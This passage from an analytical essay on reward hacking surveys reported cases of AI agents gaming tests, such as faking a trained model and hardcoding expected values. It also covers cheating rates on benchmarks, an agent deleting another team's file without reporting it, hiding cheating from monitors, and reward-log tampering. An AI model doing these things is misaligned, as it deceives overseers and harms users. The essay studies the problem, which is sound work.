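Reports about language models fit the prediction about hard tasks fairly well. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* observes that many exploits come after a model has tried and failed to do a task normally. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that trains a language model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, so that the copy would look trained. In another,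 Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a program seven times faster legitimately, found that further changes broke some tests, and wrote the expected values into the code. However, cases that people choose to report are a poor guide to frequency, and the essay leaves open how often models exploit tasks they could have done honestly.

In more systematic measurements from 2025, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, and o3 reward hacked in every run on one of those problems. Difficulty may explain the gap, but METR thinks it at least as likely that the cause was o3's ability to see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The two sets also used different harnesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban,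 2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks and harnesses, not estimates of how common reward hacking is in frontier models.

An agent playing chess against a strong engine has almost no chance of winning honestly. In the revised figures for the experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, given in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally, while the older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs. This is what we would expect from the calculation when $h = 0$. The doubts about the experiment's prompt still apply, however, since an instruction to beat an unbeatable opponent might suggest to a model that the tester did not have normal play in mind.

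Something similar happened by accident during the UK tests, when a configuration error made one task impossible to complete in the normal way. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models on easy and hard programming problems, and the easy ones were among the most exploited of their eight settings, which seems to contradict the prediction. But every problem in both groups included one test with a wrong expected output, so no honest solution could pass all the tests. Cheating was probably easier on the easy problems, because a model that could solve the problem needed to add only one special case, while a model that couldn't would have had to fake several answers. Difficulty can therefore reduce exploitation as well as encourage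 it. Exploitation should depend on how much more likely an agent is to succeed by cheating than by honest work, and that gap was very large on these easy problems.

### Finding an exploit and learning to use it

Even if a capable agent can find exploits, training makes exploiting them a habit only if the agent tries an exploit often enough for the rewards to reinforce it.

Imagine a policy that special-cases the tests with probability $p$ and otherwise works honestly, where a single weight $\theta$ sets $p$ along an S-shaped logistic curve. If the returns include effort and deductions, the average REINFORCE update is

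$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, p(1-p)\,(V_{\text{exploit}} - V_{\text{honest}}).$$

For the middling agent on the ordinary repair, the difference in value is $0.55 - 0.40 = 0.15$. If the agent tries the exploit once in a thousand runs, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001. If it tries it in half its runs, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, so the weight moves about 250 times faster. Training therefore cannot reinforce an exploit the agent never tries, and one it seldom tries can stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly, even though its value was higher from the beginning.

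*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports an experiment that seems to have stalled near the start of this curve. The researchers assembled about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed evaluator. A secure evaluator checked whether a solution worked. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 8 and 14 billion weights.

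The gap between the flawed and secure evaluators' scores, used to measure reward hacking, grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this overstates how much the models learned to hack, because many of the "hacks" were honest but buggy programs that the flawed evaluator had passed. The models learned to exploit the evaluator at a reasonable speed only when the prompt told them to look for exploits, as one would expect if the obstacle was that they rarely tried.

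EleutherAI suspects a different cause, that Qwen models do not readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. To test this, it trained models directly on examples of 13 of 26 types of exploit and tested them on the rest. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

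Two models with the same measured ability to find exploits thus differed at least fivefold in how often they used them unprompted. This seriously limits any argument from capability alone, because in models that people actually train, the ability to find exploits may be a poor predictor of how often they use them. The result doesn't refute the four premises, which concern what reward favours in the long run.

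Large-scale reinforcement learning seems to narrow that distance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four exploited their tasks more often after training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, rates roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% elsewhere, perhaps because so much of the training had involved code.

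The comparison cannot separate a model's ability to find exploits from its inclination to use them. Before the extra training, some of the models had too much trouble with the more complicated tasks to exploit them at all. The researchers also could not see whether the training had rewarded exploits directly or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Giving an already trained model more time to think had a weaker effect. All six models in that test exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less exploitation.

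### Rates in 2026

If capability alone drove exploitation, the strongest models would have the highest rates. Some older evidence pointed this way. NIST reviewed runs on 40 cybersecurity tasks and found four cases of a model solving a task by finding the solution online. All four came from GPT-5 and o3, two of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and none from the nine other models, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

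The UK tests in July 2026 were larger. Models had to find strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems, and the institute counted it as cheating if they went outside the task or broke its rules, for instance by searching for published answers or attacking the wrong system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance, so these figures aren't evidence that newer versions cheat more.

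In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. This reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is its average cheating rate across the scenarios.

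| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. METR's 2025 figures come from different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so the drop from o3's rates to Astra's does not measure progress.

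The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% as Fable 5.2, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the leading models is uncertain, but a margin of that size can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Astra and Fable 5.2 were among the most capable public models when the tracker appeared, and both ranked near the top for honesty. The simple prediction that more capable agents cheat more is therefore wrong for this benchmark. The more careful prediction is still consistent with these results, because the strongest models can often do ordinary tasks like these honestly.

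### What a low rate can mean

The rate of visible cheating could fall because models have become better at doing tasks honestly, because their training has improved, or because they have become better at hiding their cheating. These explanations lead to very different predictions about what a model will do next.

If honest ability explains a low exploitation rate, the model has stopped exploiting these tasks because it no longer needs to. The strong agent in the hotel example repairs the ordinary bug properly but fakes the hard one, so it would cheat again as soon as customers gave it harder work. Contradictory tests like those of Zhong and colleagues are a good way to check for this, because no model can pass them honestly, however capable it is.

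Better training would be more reassuring. The difference between Qwen and GPT-OSS shows that models with similar ability to find exploits can differ greatly in how often they use them, and the UK institute also attributed much of models' behavior, good or bad, to training, including alignment training. Faisal reports a rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 on the tracker, against 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. Better training may well explain the drop, but the newer model was probably also better at the tasks.

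Concealment is the most worrying explanation, and developers could cause it by accident. An obvious remedy for reward hacking is to have a second model watch for it and deduct reward whenever it finds some. In the hotel example, this lowers $q$. At $q = 0.6$ the exploit is worth only 0.15, less than honest work. But if an agent learns to disguise the exploit and gets $q$ back up to 0.8, the exploit is worth 0.55 again, so training rewards disguise as well as honesty. METR warned of this in 2025 and suggested that developers use the second model to find flaws in the scoring code, and then repair them, instead of punishing the agent. It also said that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, people should look more carefully before assuming the problem had gone away.

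The UK tests give some reason for concern that cheating can go undetected. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not catch every case.

Complicated exploits may be harder to hide. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. This helps only people who can read the reasoning, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that most of the leading models they tested gave outsiders either a summary of it or nothing.

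Another approach is to detect reward hacking without relying on anyone's judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in realistic programming tasks so that software can record whether a model uses one. A model can't lower its measured rate of exploitation by misdescribing its work, but it could still avoid a planted exploit if it suspects a test.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a few responses in which a model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Such remarks were very rare, but a model can suspect a test without writing so. They also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing the suspicion made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. None of this is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved differently because Gray Swan was testing it, and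 its 0.8% may reflect how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Finding out would require measuring how often it cheats on tasks that it cannot complete honestly and has no reason to think are tests.

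## How a small error in the evaluator becomes a large loss

An exploit requires only that the evaluator and the intended goal disagree somewhere. The size of the resulting loss is a separate matter. The best-known warning is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997. The law is not quantitative, but researchers have since made it precise in several ways. The outcomes they predict range from mild disappointment to catastrophe, depending mostly on what they assume about the error.

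### Two rewards that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

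In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 to the owner. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the robot cannot raise its score by switching to a set of rooms worth less to the owner, even though the kitchen still scores 0.

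This encouraging result depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that over any set of policies containing an open subset, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. A set is open if a small enough change to any policy in it, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies that choose randomly among actions contains an open subset.

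The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it in that state, with later occasions counting for less. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point and every reward is a linear function, whose direction of fastest increase we can draw as an arrow. The arrows for the proxy and the true reward differ by some angle $\theta$. If we scale both arrows to length one and take a small step in the direction of the proxy arrow minus the true arrow, the proxy return rises in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$ and the true return falls in the same proportion. An open set always has room for this step. The argument fails only if the arrows point the same way or one has zero length, which are the two exceptions in the theorem.

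The hotel's tests illustrate both the theorem and its limits. Suppose the agent can repair the program honestly, special-case the tests, or leave the program alone, for scores of 10, 10 and 6. Let the true reward be the share of future guests staying across 29 February whom the program charges correctly, which is 1, 0 and 0. Among these three policies there is no reversal. If the agent can mix them, however, reversals appear at once:

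| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Honest in 98% of runs, no change in 2% | 9.92 | 0.98 |
| Honest in 97% of runs, special-casing in 3% | 10.00 | 0.97 |
| Honest in 50% of runs, no change in 50% | 8.00 | 0.50 |
| Always special-casing | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the true return by 0.01, while moving from the third to the fourth loses everything the agent had achieved. Under the theorem, both count equally as hacking. Restricting the agent to policies that score well doesn't help, because the result also holds for policies close to the proxy's optimum, as Skalse and colleagues show. However, switching from always repairing honestly to always special-casing doesn't count as hacking, because the proxy return stays at ten.

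The theorem also does not cover whether training would make the harmful change. The definition is symmetric, so a pair can be hackable because of an elaborate behaviour that scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking".

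### Errors in the agent's predictions

An agent that plans can have the same problem even when its evaluator is perfect, because it chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a *world model*, and those predictions may be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition by Skalse and colleagues, calling a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world.

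The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next. The new proof instead compares the slopes of predicted and real return. At a given policy, either both returns rise in the same direction, or some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists at any policy, the two returns must rank all policies identically. The conclusion is therefore the same as for rewards, but world models are worse in one respect. On a finite set of policies, designers can nearly always find a proxy reward that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, but there is no similar guarantee for world models.

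This work also addresses the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective number of steps that the agent plans ahead. Rearranging the paper's bound gives the largest margin $\varepsilon$ by which the model can favour one policy while the world favours the other:

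$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1+\delta(H-1)}.$$

In the worst case, with an error of 1%, an agent that plans 10 steps ahead can be wrong by about 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10. With the same error, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead can be wrong by about 50 out of 100, and so lose half of the maximum return.

### A reward for the wrong step

Errors in the reward itself can grow just as much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which a designer rewards a step towards the goal as if it had value in itself. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal state with a large reward, and returns to the common state.

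Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 200 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round gets 199 every 102 steps, or 1.95 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 2 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. This error of 3 is small compared with the goal's reward of 200, but under the proxy, staying in the intermediate state is now worth 2 per step and going round is worth 1.98. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

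Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) explain this with the same kind of picture as before. Since no policy can visit the goal often, the achievable points form a long, flat triangle. One edge joins the best policy to the worst, and the arrow for the true reward is almost perpendicular to it, so tilting the arrow slightly changes which end scores higher. Van Roy thinks the same confusion explains a 2017 result by Christiano and colleagues, who trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people's choices between clips of play. The agent climbed a ladder that the player must climb to reach a key, but it stayed at the top.

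Training usually reaches such a policy gradually, and the true reward may rise for a while first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2023) explains why. Suppose an agent can divide up to ten hours between work that the tests mostly check, $a$, and work that they mostly miss, $b$. The proxy is $2a+b$ and the true reward is $a+3b$. Starting from zero hours, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of $a$ for every hour of $b$. The hours run out at $a=6.7$ and $b=3.3$, where both rewards are 16.7. The agent can then raise the proxy only by swapping $b$ for $a$. Once all ten hours go to $a$, the proxy has risen to 20 and the true reward has fallen to 10.

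The pair of rewards was hackable from the start, but training did no harm until it reached the limit of what the agent could do. An early trial in which both rewards rise is therefore weak evidence that they will keep rising together.

### Choosing the highest score

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how errors are distributed, and a simple model of selection makes this clear. A designer generates many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, where

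$$\text{score} = \text{value} + \text{error}.$$

Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 1,000 draws from this distribution averages 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the best score averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is value:

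$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{score}=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{value})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{value})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances the share is half, so the winner's value averages about 2.3. The designer expected 4.6, but 2.3 is still far better than a random pick would average, and adding candidates would raise it further. Under these assumptions, a flawed evaluator wastes part of the selection effort, but selecting harder never lowers the winner's average value.

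The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the expected value of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. A very high score then almost always comes from one enormous error, which is about as likely in a bad answer as in a good one.

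The table below shows both cases. In the heavy-tailed rows, the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for $x \ge 1$. The value is standard normal in every row.

| Error | Candidates | Average winning score | Average value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
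| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 56 | 0.08 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1,770 | 0.003 |

When the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, raising the number of candidates from a thousand to a million makes the score about thirty times higher but removes nearly all the remaining value.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave like this. The scores that two open models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion weights, gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate, but the best one scored only 1.9 above the average, and a language model would almost never have produced it. These results are reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

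A score with a ceiling, such as the hotel's ten tests, can't have a heavy tail, but it also can't be used to choose between attempts that reach the ceiling. If 1% of attempts are honest repairs and 5% are special-cased, all of them score ten, and a designer who picks a top scorer at random gets an honest repair one time in six.

Light tails guarantee progress only if the error is also independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large normal errors on answers whose value lies between −1 and 1. The highest scores then nearly all come from this middle group, so the winner's expected value can't keep growing. (They put its limit at 0. It is actually 1, because the better answers within the group need a slightly smaller error to win.)

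### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues studied optimisation against trained reward models. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard in place of people. They had this gold model label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

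They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For choosing the best of $n$ answers it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

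where the second curve is for reinforcement learning and the constants depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. They fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

According to that formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the score peaked when the designer chose among 1,000 answers, the designer would have to choose among roughly 50 billion to lose the whole gain. Best-of-$n$ selection therefore leaves a fairly wide margin for error. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

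The falling part of the curve rules out the simple model with normal, independent errors. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it when answers become far too long. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar explanation. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so if true scores fall, the likely cause is that error and value depend on each other.

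One result from Gao and colleagues complicates the argument that more capable agents exploit their evaluators more. When they replaced a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. But they tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

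Later measurements broadly agree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted well with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

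Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver. The peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. They also proved an upper limit of this form for a model in which the agent picks among independent normal draws using the comparisons:

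$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Only more data can, and it does so very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

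The fit is good, although plain $\log M$ fits about as well for the smallest proxy. All of these experiments use a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues selected among answers that an ordinary chat model had produced. The experiments are good evidence about moderate optimisation against a learned evaluator, but they include nothing like a test file that an agent can open, where a single discovery takes the score to its maximum.

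### How bad the loss could be

In every example so far except the three-state one, the worst outcome has been work that is no better than none. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would do much worse. They compare two agents. The first acts at random and does little good or harm. The second understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and might rearrange the world into something useless to people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two agents' results.

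In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages but risks a catastrophic blackout. The utility could forbid this change, but it could not list every such change in advance.

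The central theorem concerns how much a proxy must convey about the true reward to be safe:

$$I(\text{true};\text{proxy}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,u).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. $D$ measures the gap between the safety threshold $v$ and $u$, the approximate result of maximising an arbitrary reward. The factor $1/p$ appears because any one safe outcome may be unachievable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

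If $v$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.01, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. With $p$ at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is less than a large training dataset. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they think only a tiny fraction of possible outcomes are safe.

The theorem's weakest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so someone who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. The researchers acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, arguing that each group might be as hard to achieve as a single outcome. That seems too pessimistic for a group like "the grid runs much as it did last year", which an agent could nearly always achieve by changing very little. For such a group, $p$ is close to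 1 and the requirement nearly disappears. The theorem is therefore more convincing for agents asked to do something radically new. Even under its assumptions, moderate optimisation of the same proxy can do better than none.

### Neglect of unmeasured qualities

An agent can also let its designers down without finding any exploit, by putting its effort where the evaluator looks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a proof that every optimised agent will do this to some extent. They start from four axioms:

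1. The quality of the agent's work has $N \ge 2$ dimensions.
2. The evaluator's output has fewer dimensions, $K < N$.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluator.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, $B$.

The intended goal is a weighted sum of the qualities, with weights $w_i$. Each quality depends only on the effort $e_i$ that the agent puts into it, through a function $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different, *effective* weights:

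$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluator measures quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the evaluator's weight on quality $i$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluator, rather than the intended goal, drives the agent's behaviour.

Their main proposition is that the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured quality than the designers would want, as long as the ideal allocation gives that quality some effort and the agent doesn't abandon any quality entirely. The agent does best when another hour of effort would add the same weighted amount to each quality. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is lowest for the unmeasured qualities, at $1-\lambda$. Suppose one of them received at least its ideal amount of effort. To keep the weighted gains equal, every measured quality would then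 need more than its ideal amount, and every other unmeasured quality at least its ideal amount. The total would exceed the effort budget, which is a contradiction.

Wang and Huang present this as an instance of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying more for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so weak incentives can be better than strong ones. Wang and Huang mainly add that developers can inspect a reward model and calculate its weights, which employers can't do with a supervisor's judgement. Developers could then predict, before releasing an agent, which qualities it will neglect.

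The proposition guarantees a loss, but not a large one. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two qualities, only one of which the evaluator measures. Each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, and all weights are 1. Total value is highest when the agent spends five hours on each. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent spends eight hours on the measured quality and two on the other, and total value falls by 5%. Even at $\lambda = 1$, where the agent optimizes only the score, the loss is only 29%.

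The axioms are also weaker than they look. An evaluator that reported the correct weighted sum of all the qualities would satisfy the second axiom, because its output would be a single number, yet an agent maximising that number would divide its effort ideally. Wang and Huang reply to a related objection that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, which is true, but that direction could be the right one. The proof instead depends on the assumption, built into the effective weights, that some qualities have no influence on the score.

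The fixed budget matters because it forces the agent to trade one quality against another. If the agent could instead work longer on any quality, with a separate penalty for the time spent on each, a stronger reward for one would not reduce its work on the others. Some neglect would remain, but only because the effective weights already undervalue unmeasured qualities. Budgets also grow, so a more capable agent can neglect a quality and still deliver more of it. With 25 hours, the agent at $\lambda=0.5$ spends five on the unmeasured quality, as much as an ideal agent with ten hours.

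Separable production, the assumption that each quality depends only on its own effort, is harder to accept. Often an agent can't score well without the unmeasured quality. Suppose the evaluator measures whether a repair works on many unpredictable dates, but not how well the agent understands the program. If the agent spends $e_1$ hours writing the repair and $e_2$ hours understanding the program, the measured quality is $\sqrt{e_1e_2}$ and the unmeasured quality is $\sqrt{e_2}$. An agent that cares only about the score now spends five hours on each. The ideal is four hours writing and six understanding, so the loss is about 1.5%, compared with 29% before. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such connections weaken the distortion without eliminating it, but in this example the connection eliminates nearly all of it. A similar connection may have helped Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents, whose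 better flying raised both the proxy and the true reward.

An exploit lets an agent score well without understanding the program, for example by copying four dates from a test file. The model doesn't represent this directly, because in it high measured quality is always real. It therefore fits an employee who neglects unmeasured work better than one who falsifies results.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. They assume that each tool adds one quality to check and that a fixed share of tool pairs add one more each. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can run ten checks per tool could cover all 55 qualities but only about 20% of the 5,050. The count is plausible, but it treats every interaction as equally important and assumes that each needs its own check. One test booking for February 2028,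 for example, would use the calendar, the price calculation and the payment system together, and an error in any of them could show up in the bill.

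## Agents that take control of the reward process

An agent that games its evaluator still has to produce something that scores well. If the agent can also change the record where the evaluator stores the score, it can skip that step. An agent that plans for reward treats this tampering like any other action whose reward it can predict.

### Editing the log

Suppose the hotel's agent works through a long series of repairs, averaging 0.6 of the maximum reward per repair, and then discovers that it has permission to edit the log file from which the training system reads its scores. If the agent ranks actions by predicted reward, editing the log becomes another option to rank, along with opening the test file and adding the leap-year rule. The reward for editing the log is also the easiest to predict, because the log will show a full score whatever happens to the hotel's guests.

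Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove in a few lines that such an agent will always tamper. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always yields 1, and honest work yields at most $r$ on average, where $r$ is less than 1. An agent that tampers at every step gets a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most possible. If it works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best, it gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

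$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r.$$

The hotel's agent therefore gives up at least 0.4 with every honest repair. The result holds for any discount rate, including $\gamma = 0$, so making the agent short-sighted doesn't help if it can edit the log immediately.

The proof is short because it assumes that the agent knows how to tamper, that tampering never fails, and that nobody reacts to it. A realistic argument has to relax all three assumptions.

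### The delusion box

An agent usually has to find out whether it can tamper with its reward process. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do.

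Ring and Orseau place a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent does something in the world and also gives the box a program for rewriting the next observation. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
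| Reward-maximising | The reward number in its observations | Yes, to show a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Yes, to show the goal as achieved |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently |

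The reward maximiser doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Ring and Orseau take the least favourable case, in which the agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there and would otherwise have earned full reward. Even then, it uses the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

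With $\bar r = 0.6$, the threshold is about 71%. In practice the agent might lose very little by trying the box, in which case it would try it much sooner.

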